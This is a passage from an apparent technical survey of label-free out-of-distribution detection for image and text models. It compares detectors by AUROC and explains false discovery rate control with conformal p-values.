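| | Glow (Adam) | 0.063 | 0.862 | 0.766 | 0.861 | 0.859 |
| | Hierarchical VAE | 0.064 | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 | 0.818 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | PixelCNN++ (downloaded) | 0.515 | 0.546 | 0.533 | 0.554 | 0.545 |
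| | Glow (Adam) | 0.521 | 0.551 | 0.569 | 0.578 | 0.577 |
| | Hierarchical VAE | 0.534 | 0.549 | 0.580 | 0.588 | 0.594 |

### When the combination helps

The experiments use five models for each of three dataset pairs, which gives 15 comparisons. Fisher's method has a higher AUROC than both of its components in 11 of them and a higher AUROC than DoSE in 12. The mean AUROC over all 15 is 0.659 for typicality, 0.733 for the score statistic, 0.753 for DoSE and 0.762 for Fisher's method. The largest gain over the better component, from 0.882 to 0.937, is in the first row of the table.

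In the other four comparisons, one component beats the combination. Two of these involve the FashionMNIST models mentioned earlier, for which typicality is close to chance. The other two are on SVHN, where the combination is behind by less than 0.01. In all four, the combination does much better than the weaker component.

None of the methods separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The combination beats both components for all five models, but its AUROCs are only 0.55 to 0.59.

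On SVHN, the raw gradient norm does better than Fisher's method for both PixelCNN++ models, with AUROCs of 0.801 and 0.792 against 0.683 and 0.730. But when the datasets are swapped, the raw norm fails for PixelCNN++, while Fisher's method has an AUROC of 0.991, slightly above the plain likelihood's 0.982. For the Glow models, Fisher's method and the likelihood are within 0.003 of each other on the swapped datasets, so combining the statistics does almost no harm where the likelihood already works.

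The score statistic also needs a reasonably good model. Bergamin and colleagues fitted CIFAR-10 with a mixture of 50 Gaussians, which describes photographs poorly, and the score statistic's AUROC on SVHN was 0.351. Typicality alone reached 0.676, and combining it with the score statistic lowered the AUROC to 0.610.

A further comparison used DoSE with its original statistics, which are specific to Glow or to VAEs, instead of the two general ones. Fisher's method and DoSE each did better on four of the eight combinations of model and OOD dataset. With Glow, for example, Fisher's method scored higher on SVHN (0.861 against 0.782 for DoSE), while DoSE scored higher on MNIST (0.957 against 0.884). A team that already knows which type of model it will use therefore has no clear reason to prefer the general statistics based on detection alone.

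Pairs of images from one source are usually easier to detect than single images. The AUROC of Fisher's method rises from 0.937 to 0.993 for PixelCNN++ with dropout on MNIST, and from 0.730 to 0.823 for the downloaded PixelCNN++ on SVHN. The gain on CIFAR-100 is smaller. But DoSE does worse on pairs for the Glow model trained with RMSProp on FashionMNIST. Its AUROC falls from 0.890 to 0.720, while Fisher's method rises to 0.919 and the score statistic alone reaches 0.959.

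### Training runs and resizing methods

Bergamin and colleagues compared two checkpoints of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 with RMSProp. Both had a test likelihood of 3.62 bits per dimension, but from the first to the second, the AUROC on SVHN fell from 0.865 to 0.853 for typicality, from 0.794 to 0.689 for the score statistic and from 0.868 to 0.828 for Fisher's method. With Adam, the AUROC for Fisher's method fell from 0.861 to 0.840. Checkpoints with the same likelihood can therefore differ in how well they detect OOD inputs, so likelihood alone is not enough to choose between them.

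Training the hierarchical VAE five times on CIFAR-10 gave similar results. On SVHN, the standard deviation of the AUROC across the five models was 0.003 for typicality, 0.026 for the score statistic and 0.014 for the combination. The combination had a higher average than typicality (0.884 versus 0.871), which changes one of the conclusions above, since typicality was slightly ahead for the single VAE in the table. Differences of 0.01 between methods in that table are therefore too small to interpret. The variation is about as large on FashionMNIST, where five VAEs average 0.922 for the combination and the paper's tables list both 0.938 and 0.971 for what appears to be the same model.

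Resizing the OOD images differently has a much larger effect. CelebA photographs measure 218 by 178 pixels, and researchers shrink them to 32 by 32 to match CIFAR-10. Bilinear interpolation, the default in the PyTorch library, blends neighbouring pixels, which makes the images soft. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies single pixels and keeps hard edges. Lanczos interpolation gives intermediate results. The table shows the AUROCs for the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam, using the same faces as OOD data each time.

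| Interpolation | Likelihood | Typicality | Score statistic | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 0.531 | 0.391 | 0.585 | 0.482 |
| Lanczos | 0.750 | 0.618 | 0.644 | 0.646 |
| Nearest | 0.932 | 0.883 | 0.835 | 0.902 |

With bilinear interpolation, the combination falls below chance because of typicality, whose AUROC of 0.391 means that the faces usually have log-likelihoods closer to the CIFAR-10 average than CIFAR-10 photographs do. Nearest-neighbour interpolation leaves hard edges that lower the likelihood of the faces and make them easy to detect, which fits the earlier finding that simple images have high likelihoods. The detector in the last row may therefore be responding more to the resizing than to the faces.

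The choice of interpolation could also explain why earlier papers disagreed about this task. With bilinear interpolation, Bergamin and colleagues obtained likelihood results close to those of three earlier papers, but with nearest-neighbour interpolation their results were close to those of Morningstar and colleagues. Bergamin and colleagues ask researchers to report how they prepared CelebA.

### High AUROC with low power

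Bergamin and colleagues report AUROCs and, for tests that correct for multiple testing, curves of both error rates. They do not include a table of the false positive rate achieved at a fixed threshold, and these results do not give the share of OOD images that a detector would catch at a 1% false positive rate.

A detector can have an AUROC near 1 and still detect no OOD inputs at a low false positive rate. Suppose it sees 10,000 inlier photographs, of which 200 are badly overexposed. The overexposed photographs have larger detection statistics than every OOD image, and the other 9,800 have smaller ones. A random OOD image then has a larger statistic than a random inlier 98% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.98. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the detector may flag only 100 inliers. Its threshold must therefore fall among the overexposed photographs, above every OOD image, so it detects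 no OOD images. At a 5% false positive rate, the same detector detects all of them. In general, only an AUROC above 0.99 guarantees that a detector will detect any OOD inputs at a 1% false positive rate.

A milder case is more likely in practice. If the statistics of inliers and OOD images follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUROC determines the power. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, the power at a false positive rate of $\alpha$ is

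$$\Phi\Big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}) - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\Big).$$

The next table applies this formula to four published AUROCs for Fisher's method. The detection rates are calculations under the normal assumption, not measurements.

| Task and model | AUROC | Power at 5% FPR | Power at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, hierarchical VAE | 0.588 | 9% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Glow (Adam) | 0.861 | 46% | 21% |
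| FashionMNIST against MNIST, PixelCNN++ (dropout) | 0.937 | 70% | 44% |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++ | 0.991 | 96% | 85% |

Under this assumption, even in the best result for PixelCNN++ with dropout across the three main dataset pairs, the test would miss more than half of the handwritten digits at a 1% false positive rate.

### Detectors that use diffusion models

Later work on label-free detection has moved towards diffusion models. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compares 13 detectors, ten of which use a diffusion model. Its main benchmark has 12 pairs of datasets, made by using each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA as the training data against the other three. The table lists five of the detectors with their average AUROC over these pairs and their time per image on one A100 graphics card. The time for SCOPED comes from Barkley and colleagues.

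| Detector | What it measures | Average AUROC | Passes through the network | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | reconstruction error | 0.817 | 350 | 3.62 |
| DiffPath | shape of the path from image to noise | 0.784 | 10 | 0.29 |
| SCOPED | ratio of squared diffusion score to curvature | 0.756 | 2, plus 2 derivative computations | not given |
| EigenScore | spread of the plausible clean images | 0.838 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
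| DUO | reconstruction error and feature sensitivity | 0.897 | 197 | 0.28 |

DiffPath detects OOD inputs from the geometry of the trajectory along which a diffusion model turns an image into noise. In this comparison, it uses a single model trained on CelebA for every dataset. DiffPathV2, a 2025 successor, has an average AUROC of 0.810. The trajectory methods need little compute and sometimes work very well. DiffPath separates CelebA from both CIFAR datasets perfectly, but its AUROC is only 0.328 with SVHN as the training data and CelebA as the OOD data.

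EigenScore, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, starts from a different property of the denoiser. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and a denoiser trained to minimise squared error predicts their average. The posterior covariance describes how they vary around that average. If the noisy image is $x_t = \alpha_t x + \beta_t \epsilon$, with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and $D$ is the ideal denoiser, then

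$$\operatorname{Cov}[x \mid x_t] = \frac{\beta_t^2}{\alpha_t}\,\frac{\partial D(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The covariance can therefore be computed from how the output changes when the input changes slightly. EigenScore finds the covariance's leading eigenvalues by repeated passes through the network, which is why it needs so much computation. It was the first detector in this comparison to do well on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.880, while the other earlier detectors score at most 0.618. On CIFAR-100 against CelebA, its AUROC falls to 0.427.

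### Why DUO combines two signals

The first of DUO's two signals is reconstruction error. The detector adds noise to an image, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and measures the squared difference between the result and the original. In DUO's experiments with CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, reconstruction error alone has an AUROC of 0.148. The model therefore usually restores SVHN's house numbers better than CIFAR-10's photographs, even though it was trained on CIFAR-10.

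Javid and colleagues explain this by splitting the error into two parts. Let $D_p$ be the ideal denoiser for inliers and $D_q$ the ideal denoiser for the OOD data. The average error of $D_p$ on OOD images equals the error that even $D_q$ would make, plus the average squared distance between the outputs of the two denoisers. Subtracting the average error on inliers gives

$$\Delta = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|x - D_q(x_t)\|^2 - \mathbb{E}_p\|x - D_p(x_t)\|^2}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|D_q(x_t) - D_p(x_t)\|^2}_{\text{cost of the wrong denoiser}}.$$

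Only the first part can be negative. If OOD images are simple enough, they are easier to denoise than inliers even with the wrong denoiser. A separate denoiser trained on SVHN's images of house numbers provided estimates of the two parts. For models of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the extra error from using the wrong denoiser offset only 18% to 51% of the difference that made the house numbers easier to denoise. This reversal resembles the one that affects the plain likelihood, where simplicity also plays a part.

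The second signal is feature sensitivity. DUO moves the noisy image a small step forwards and backwards along 32 random directions and records how the activations of an intermediate layer respond. It adds up the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance of these responses. This kind of signal can work where reconstruction fails. Suppose the inliers lie on two parallel sheets and the OOD inputs lie midway between them. Under heavy noise, the denoiser cannot tell which sheet an input came from, so it predicts a point near the middle. OOD inputs are already near the middle, so their reconstruction errors are small. But the denoiser's prediction changes fastest in the middle, where a small step makes one sheet more likely than the other, so sensitivity is higher for OOD inputs.

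DUO measures sensitivity at three noise levels, which takes $3 \times 32 \times 2 = 192$ passes, and reconstruction error at five, which brings the total to 197. It standardises both signals on 500 in-distribution images and takes their weighted sum. It also uses these images to choose the noise levels, the layer and the weights. For the layer and the weights, rotated and flipped copies of the images stand in for OOD examples. The resulting weights for CIFAR-10 are 0.21 for reconstruction error and 0.79 for sensitivity.

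DUO's average AUROC of 0.897 is about six points above EigenScore's 0.838, and DUO takes about one thirty-fourth of the time per image. Most of the improvement comes from pairs with SVHN as the OOD data, such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where DUO scores 0.986 and EigenScore 0.810. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, DUO scores 0.876 and EigenScore does slightly better. DUO also does well on larger images. With a model of human faces at 256 by 256 pixels, it detects animal faces with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.818 for the best earlier detector, and microscope images with 0.999, compared with 0.998.

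As with Fisher's method, combining the signals helps on average but not everywhere. The next table shows the two signals separately.

| Training data and OOD data | Reconstruction error | Sensitivity | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 pairs | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-100, CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |

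On each of the last two pairs, one signal is at or below chance and makes the combination worse. No fixed weight would suit both, since the first pair needs less weight on reconstruction error and the second needs more. Choosing the layer and noise levels with examples from one OOD dataset, usually CelebA, raised the average to 0.920 and raised CIFAR-100 against CelebA from 0.544 to 0.769. The gain on CelebA is unsurprising, because the tuning examples came from the same dataset as the test images, but it still suggests that rotated and flipped photographs are an imperfect substitute for faces.

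Javid and colleagues report AUROCs but no false positive rate at a fixed threshold. Their tests use 500 inliers and 500 OOD images per pair. At a 1% threshold, we would expect only about five false alarms among 500 inliers, too few to check the rate with any precision. Computing conformal p-values for DUO would require new inliers, because the 500 calibration images have already influenced the detector.

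### Disagreement between published results

The six-point gain comes from a single comparison, which the DUO paper's team ran itself. One team member also helped to develop EigenScore. Results for the same detector vary by much more than six points between papers. Barkley and colleagues list AUROCs for several of the same detectors, taken from their earlier SCOPED paper. These are the two sets of figures for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

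| Detector | Javid and colleagues | Barkley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.545 | 0.091 |
| WAIC | 0.760 | 0.143 |
| Typicality test | 0.714 | 0.870 |
| DoSE | 0.752 | 0.955 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.944 | 0.390 |
| DiffPath | 0.729 | 0.910 |
| SCOPED | 0.658 | 0.814 |

DDPM-OOD is the best of the seven in one column and among the worst in the other. Differences in the trained models, image preparation and test samples could all contribute to this difference, as the experiments with checkpoints and CelebA suggest. SCOPED also scores higher in its own paper, where it averages 0.892 over nine pairs with CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA as the training data, than in the DUO paper, where it averages 0.803 over the same pairs.

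A ranking of detectors is therefore trustworthy only if one group ran all of them on the same models and images. Neither paper compares the diffusion detectors with the combination of typicality and the score statistic. Both include the typicality test on its own, but not Fisher's method or the score statistic.

### From pixels to representations

The detectors described so far model pixels, except DUO, which uses the internal features of a pixel model. Barkley and colleagues instead apply a detector to the vectors that a large pretrained network, or backbone, produces from images or text. They leave the backbone unchanged and use no class labels. Their May 2026 study covers 59 pairings of a backbone with a detection task, 51 in vision and eight in language.

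The experiments compare two detectors that use the vectors. The first fits a single Gaussian to the vectors of the training data and measures the Mahalanobis distance of a new vector from the mean, which accounts for the spread in each direction. The second, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the vectors and computes SCOPED's ratio of score to curvature. The diffusion model has about 8 million parameters and trains in two minutes on one graphics card. For a Qwen3 language model with 4 billion parameters, ReSCOPED adds 5.4 milliseconds per input, since it needs only one pass through the small model and one derivative computation.

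The two detectors give nearly the same results with stronger backbones, but which one is better depends on the task when the backbone is weak. The table shows this for an image task and a text task. In the image task, the inliers are photographs from 200 ImageNet categories, and the AUROC is an average over two near-OOD collections, SSB-hard and NINCO. The backbones for this task are three sizes of DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. In the text task, the inliers are sentences from SST, a standard text dataset, and the OOD inputs are sentences from other collections.

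| Task | Backbone | Mahalanobis distance | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | DINOv3, small | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| | DINOv3, base | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| | DINOv3, large | 0.887 | 0.882 |
| SST | BERT | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The ImageNet results matter most for this argument because many AUROCs on the smaller image datasets are so close to 1 that two detectors could hardly differ. On ImageNet-200 there is still room for improvement, yet the gap between the detectors shrinks from 0.093 to 0.005. The authors conclude that the choice of detector matters less as representations improve, but their evidence covers only two detectors, and they acknowledge that others may behave differently. A larger or newer backbone doesn't improve every result.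 On SST, the Mahalanobis distance does better with the older BERT than with any Qwen3 model, and on CIFAR-10 against SVHN its AUROC falls from 0.997 with the small DINOv3 to 0.983 with the large one.

Switching from pixels to representations helps most on the near-OOD task on which the 2022 methods failed. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, SCOPED on pixels has an AUROC of 0.477, and ReSCOPED on the large DINOv3 has 0.969. The Mahalanobis distance reaches 0.970 with one pass through the backbone and no generative network. Under the normal assumption used earlier, an AUROC of 0.970 would correspond to detecting 63% of OOD images at a 1% false positive rate, against 24% for DUO's 0.876. Both percentages are again calculated rather than measured. Barkley and colleagues give AUROCs for images and add detection accuracy and precision-recall areas for text, but they don't report the false positive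 rate achieved at a fixed threshold. One of their illustrations, which follows two requests to a language model word by word, does show a threshold at the 99th percentile of in-distribution values.

The comparison with pixel models is not entirely fair. DINOv3 was trained on many other images, which may well include objects like those in CIFAR-100, whereas Glow and PixelCNN++ were trained only on the inliers. SCOPED and ReSCOPED also differ in more than their inputs, because SCOPED's diffusion model was trained on CelebA and ReSCOPED's on the inliers' vectors. Still, the Mahalanobis distance is one of the simplest detection statistics, so most of the improvement must come from the representation.

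For ordinary photographs, these results suggest trying a strong pretrained backbone before refining a statistic computed on pixels. A statistic computed on the backbone's features can be calibrated on held-out inliers in the same way as one computed on pixels. The case is less clear for data that was rare or absent in the backbone's training set, such as scans from a specialised medical instrument. The backbone's representation may discard the details that distinguish a faulty scan from a good one, and the study includes no medical images to test this.

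## False alarms when many inputs are tested

A detector with a controlled false positive rate can still raise mostly false alarms if OOD inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector has a power of 90% at a false positive rate of 5%. On average, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 OOD inputs and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 in-distribution inputs, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

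| | OOD inputs | Inliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Accepted | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. The false positive rate divides the 495 false alarms by the 9,900 inliers, which gives 5%. Dividing them by the 585 flagged inputs gives 85%, and this is the figure that matters to the person who has to check each alarm. Statisticians call it the false discovery proportion (FDP), and its expected value is the false discovery rate (FDR). If $V$ of the $R$ flagged inputs are inliers,

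$$\text{FDP} = \frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}, \qquad \text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}[\text{FDP}].$$

The maximum in the denominator makes the FDP zero when the detector flags nothing.

Unlike the false positive rate, the FDP depends on how common OOD inputs are. If half of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, the same detector would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, an FDP of about 5%. Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of inliers and OOD inputs, so a much larger share of a detector's alarms is correct there than in settings where OOD inputs are rare. With 1% OOD inputs and 90 correct alarms, the detector can raise only ten false alarms to keep the FDP at 10%, which requires a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

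### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

In practice nobody knows the share of OOD inputs in advance, so nobody can work out the right threshold this way. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, instead chooses the threshold from the p-values of the whole batch. For $m$ inputs and a target FDR of $\alpha$, it has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
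2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le \alpha k/m$.
3. Flag the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no such $k$ exists.

The table applies the procedure to ten p-values at $\alpha = 0.1$, so the limit for the $k$-th smallest is $0.01k$.

| $k$ | p-value | Limit | Within limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes | flag |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | flag |
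| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no | flag |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.04 | yes | flag |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.05 | yes | flag |
| 6 | 0.070 | 0.06 | no | accept |
| 7 | 0.310 | 0.07 | no | accept |
| 8 | 0.480 | 0.08 | no | accept |
| 9 | 0.670 | 0.09 | no | accept |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.10 | no | accept |

The fifth-smallest p-value is the largest one within its limit, so the procedure flags the five inputs with the smallest p-values. These include the third, although its p-value exceeds its limit. A fixed threshold of 0.1 would flag six inputs, and Bonferroni's rule, which here requires a p-value of at most 0.01, would flag two.

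The limits come from an estimate of the FDP. If all $m$ inputs were inliers, about $mt$ of them would have p-values of at most $t$. If the detector flags $R(t)$ inputs at that threshold, $mt/R(t)$ is therefore a conservative estimate of the FDP. At $t = 0.045$ the estimate is $0.45/5 = 9\%$, and at $t = 0.07$ it is $0.7/6 \approx 12\%$. The procedure uses the largest threshold at which the estimate is at most $\alpha$.

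In the example with 10,000 inputs, this threshold is much stricter than 5%. If the statistics of inliers and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread and the p-values are exact, then at a target FDR of 10% the procedure flags inputs with p-values below about 0.00036. It catches about 32 of the 100 OOD inputs and raises three or four false alarms, compared with 90 caught and 495 false alarms at the 5% threshold.

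### P-values that share a calibration set

The original proof of FDR control assumes independent p-values, but conformal p-values computed from the same calibration set are dependent. If that set happens to contain few extreme inliers, every new input looks more extreme by comparison, and the p-values all tend to be too small.

Bates and colleagues prove that, with $n$ calibration inputs and a continuous statistic, the p-values of any two new inliers have correlation $1/(n+2)$. Applying any function, such as the logarithm, to both p-values leaves the correlation unchanged. For example, with one calibration input, each new inlier has a p-value of 1/2 if its statistic is larger than the calibration value and 1 otherwise. Both p-values are 1/2 when the calibration value is the smallest of the three, which has probability 1/3. If the p-values were independent, this probability would be 1/4. The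 correlation is therefore $(1/3 - 1/4)/(1/4) = 1/3$.

They also prove a stronger form of positive dependence, in which the other p-values are at least as likely to be large when an inlier's p-value is larger. In a short proof, Angelopoulos and colleagues add the inlier to the calibration set and rank the other new inputs against this enlarged set. By exchangeability, the inlier's rank within the set is independent of those other ranks. Removing the inlier recovers the original p-values and lowers the count for every new input whose statistic is no greater than the inlier's. The larger the inlier's p-value, the fewer such inputs there are, so the other p-values can only stay the same or rise.

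The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR under this kind of positive dependence, keeping it at or below $\pi_0\alpha$, where $\pi_0$ is the share of inliers in the batch. For example, if a batch contains only inliers, every alarm is false, so the FDR is the probability of raising any alarm. Positive dependence concentrates the false alarms in fewer batches, which does not increase that probability.

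If half the batch is OOD, a target of 10% gives an FDR of at most 5%, so the procedure is stricter than necessary. Storey's correction estimates $\pi_0$ from the number of p-values above some value $\lambda$,

$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{1 + \#\{i : p_i > \lambda\}}{m(1-\lambda)},$$

and runs the procedure at level $\alpha/\hat\pi_0$. In the list of ten, two p-values exceed 0.5, so $\hat\pi_0 = 3/5$ and the level rises to 0.167. The procedure then also flags the sixth input, because 0.07 is below its new limit of 0.1. This correction can fail for positively dependent p-values in general, but Bates and colleagues prove that it still controls the FDR for conformal ones.

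### Fisher's method across inputs

Fisher's method can combine two statistics of one image, but it can also combine one p-value from each of $m$ images to test whether a batch contains any OOD inputs at all. Here the shared calibration set does invalidate the test. For independent p-values, each term $-2\ln p_i$ has variance 4 and the sum has variance $4m$. With correlations of $1/(n+2)$ between the terms, the variance becomes approximately

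$$4m\left(1 + \frac{m-1}{n+2}\right) \approx 4m(1+\gamma), \qquad \gamma = \frac{m}{n}.$$

Each correlation is tiny, but there are about $m^2/2$ pairs. For a large batch of inliers, Bates and colleagues show that a test with a nominal level of 5% raises a false alarm with probability

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right).$$

The false alarm rate is about 12% when the batch is as large as the calibration set and 20.5% when it is three times as large. The 20.5% is an average over calibration sets. For one calibration set in ten, the rate exceeds 71.7%, and a team with such a set would face a rate that high on every new batch of the same size.

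Bates and colleagues correct Fisher's statistic by rescaling its spread around the average of $2m$, which leaves the average unchanged. Dividing the statistic itself by $\sqrt{1+\gamma}$ would overcorrect, because it would also shrink the average, which was already right.

### How large the calibration set must be

The smallest conformal p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can flag $k$ inputs only if $1/(n+1) \le \alpha k/m$, or

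$$k \ge \frac{m}{\alpha(n+1)}.$$

The table gives the consequences for a batch of 10,000 at a target FDR of 10%.

| Calibration inputs | Smallest p-value | Fewest inputs the procedure can flag |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| 99,999 | 0.00001 | 1 |

With 999 calibration inputs, the procedure flags either nothing or at least 100 inputs. In the example with 1% OOD inputs, only about 50 inputs typically have the smallest possible p-value, 0.001. About 70 have a p-value of at most 0.002, but the procedure would require 200 to flag them, and the shortfall grows with each further increase in the p-value. The procedure therefore usually flags nothing, even though the detector detects 90% of OOD inputs at a 5% false positive rate.

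Occasionally the calibration set contains unusually few extreme inliers, and 100 or more new inputs exceed all of its values. Under the normal assumption, this happens about 2% of the time, and about 40% of the flagged inputs are then inliers. The FDR is only about 1% because the FDP is zero in the other 98% of cases. But a team with an unlucky calibration set would see an FDP of about 40% whenever the procedure flagged anything.

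With calibration-conditional p-values at $\delta = 0.1$, the FDR guarantee holds individually for at least 90% of calibration sets. However, the smallest possible p-value rises to about 0.0046 for $n = 1000$, so the minimum number of inputs the procedure can flag, if it flags any, rises from 100 to about 460.

### The experiment of Bergamin and colleagues

Bergamin and colleagues present FDR control as one of the main practical advantages of treating OOD detection as hypothesis testing. They mixed in-distribution and OOD test images, combined typicality and the score statistic for each image with Fisher's method, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the combined p-values. They plot the share of inliers flagged, which they call the Type I error, and the share of OOD images accepted against $\alpha$. For a model trained on FashionMNIST, the Type I error stays below $\alpha$, and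 they conclude that the correction works.

The curve would stay below that line even if the procedure did not control the FDR. The largest limit the procedure uses is $\alpha m/m = \alpha$, so it never flags an input with a p-value above $\alpha$. If the p-values are valid, it can flag at most about a share $\alpha$ of inliers. The curve shows the false positive rate, which does not determine the FDP. The test set had 7,000 FashionMNIST images, so a false positive rate of 5% means 350 false alarms. The FDP would then be 10% if the procedure also flagged 3,150 digits, and 50% if it flagged 350. One could compute the FDP from both curves and the sizes of the two test sets, but Bergamin and colleagues do not plot it.

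For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the procedure flagged only five images at levels below 0.2, and all five were inliers, so the FDP was 100%. This does not by itself refute FDR control, which concerns the average FDP over repeated draws of the data. For example, a procedure that flags nothing in nine repetitions out of ten and five inliers in the tenth has an FDR of 10%. The results at different levels are not separate repetitions, because they come from the same images and calibration data. A proper check would divide the inliers into calibration and test sets many times and average the FDP.

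If the false discovery rate is at most $\alpha$, the false discovery proportion is 100% with probability at most $\alpha$. A proportion of 100% is therefore unremarkable at a level of 0.19, but at 0.01 it should happen no more than once in a hundred repetitions.

The way Bergamin and colleagues computed their p-values suggests an explanation, although they do not discuss it. They used empirical p-values from 3,000 validation images, so an image that exceeds all of these on either statistic gets a p-value of zero for that statistic. Its combined p-value is then also zero, so the procedure flags it at every level. Among 7,000 inliers, about $7{,}000/3{,}001 \approx 2.3$ should exceed all the validation images on each statistic, or up to 4.7 on at least one of the two. That is close to the five images they found.

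If this explanation is right, the problem would recur in other draws. The probability that at least one of the 7,000 inliers has a higher value of a given statistic than all 3,000 validation images is $7{,}000/10{,}000 = 70\%$. If the statistics are too weak to flag any OOD images, the FDR would therefore be at least 70%, however small $\alpha$ is. Conformal p-values for the combined statistic would avoid this. With 3,000 calibration images and a batch of 14,000, the procedure at level 0.2 would flag either nothing or at least 24 images, so it could not flag just five.

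Bergamin and colleagues conclude that they can control the FDR on CIFAR-10 only at levels above 0.2, and they recommend the procedure for strong statistics. With valid p-values, the guarantee holds at every level and for any statistic, but the procedure may flag nothing if the statistic is weak.

### Bounds for the batch in hand

In *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, Song, Jin and Candès (2026) try to remove two limitations of FDR control. It gives little information about the FDP in a particular batch, and it requires the user to fix $\alpha$ in advance. A user who sees few alarms at 5% and then switches to 10% loses the guarantee.

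Their method gives an upper bound on the FDP that holds at every threshold simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It relies on the fact that the joint distribution of inlier p-values depends only on the number of calibration inputs and the number of new inliers, if the statistics have no ties. A computer can therefore simulate it by ranking random numbers, without using the model or the images. From many simulations, the method finds a curve $G(t)$ such that, with 90% probability, the share of inlier p-values at or below $t$ stays under $G(t)$ for every $t$. Treating all $m$ inputs as possible inliers gives

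$$\text{FDP}(t) \le \frac{m\,G(t)}{\max(R(t), 1)}.$$

For example, suppose the curve allows up to 25 inlier p-values at or below 0.01 in a batch of 1,000, and the detector flags 100 inputs at that threshold. The FDP is then at most 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.02 might add ten flagged inputs. Even if all ten are inliers, at most 35 of the 110 flagged inputs can be false alarms, so the bound is 35 even if the curve allows 40 at 0.02. Song and colleagues use this refinement and another that estimates how many inliers the batch contains. The user can then inspect the bounds and choose any threshold.

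### Learning from the batch

The procedures above use a detection statistic fixed before the batch arrives. AdaDetect, which Marandon and colleagues published in 2024, also learns from the batch by training a classifier to distinguish known inliers from a mixture of the calibration inputs and the new inputs. If the batch contains enough OOD inputs of one kind, the classifier can learn to recognize them without labels. Swapping calibration inputs with new inputs must not change the training result, so that the inliers' statistics remain exchangeable. When only 1% of inputs are OOD, however, the mixture contains few OOD examples for training.

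Other information can also suggest where OOD inputs are likely. Attacks on a computer network, for instance, may be concentrated at certain hours. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, use such information to weight the p-values. Weighting treats new inputs unequally, so ranking them all against one calibration set no longer gives valid results. Their method restores the guarantee by pairing each new input with an extra inlier:

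1. Compute conformal p-values for the new input and its paired inlier, using a separate calibration set.
2. Divide both by the same weight, which is larger where OOD inputs seem more likely. The rule for choosing weights must give the same result if the two members of a pair trade places.
3. For a threshold $t$, count the pairs in which the new input has the smaller value and that value is at most $t$. Call this count $A(t)$, and let $B(t)$ be the corresponding count for the paired inliers. Choose the largest $t$ for which $(1 + B(t))/A(t) \le \alpha$, and flag the $A(t)$ new inputs.

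If a new input is an inlier, both members of its pair are equally likely to have the smaller value, so $B(t)$ estimates the number of false alarms among the $A(t)$ flagged inputs. With 40 flagged inputs and a $B(t)$ of 3, the estimated FDP is $(3+1)/40 = 10\%$. Sun and colleagues prove that the method controls the FDR for any number of inputs. The method needs as many extra inliers as new inputs, and at a target of 10% it cannot flag fewer than ten inputs.

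They also propose choosing among several detectors using the batch itself. If a pair seems to contain an OOD input, the selection step assigns the smaller value to the new input. Otherwise, it assigns the two values by coin flip. It then picks the detector that would flag the most inputs. The FDR guarantee still holds because the choice cannot depend on which member of a pair is really the new input.

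Part of their proof relies on e-values, an alternative to p-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 for inliers, and larger values are stronger evidence that an input is OOD. The e-value version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th largest e-value is at least $m/(\alpha k)$ and flags those $k$ inputs. If it flags $R$ inputs, every flagged inlier has $e_i \ge m/(\alpha R)$, so

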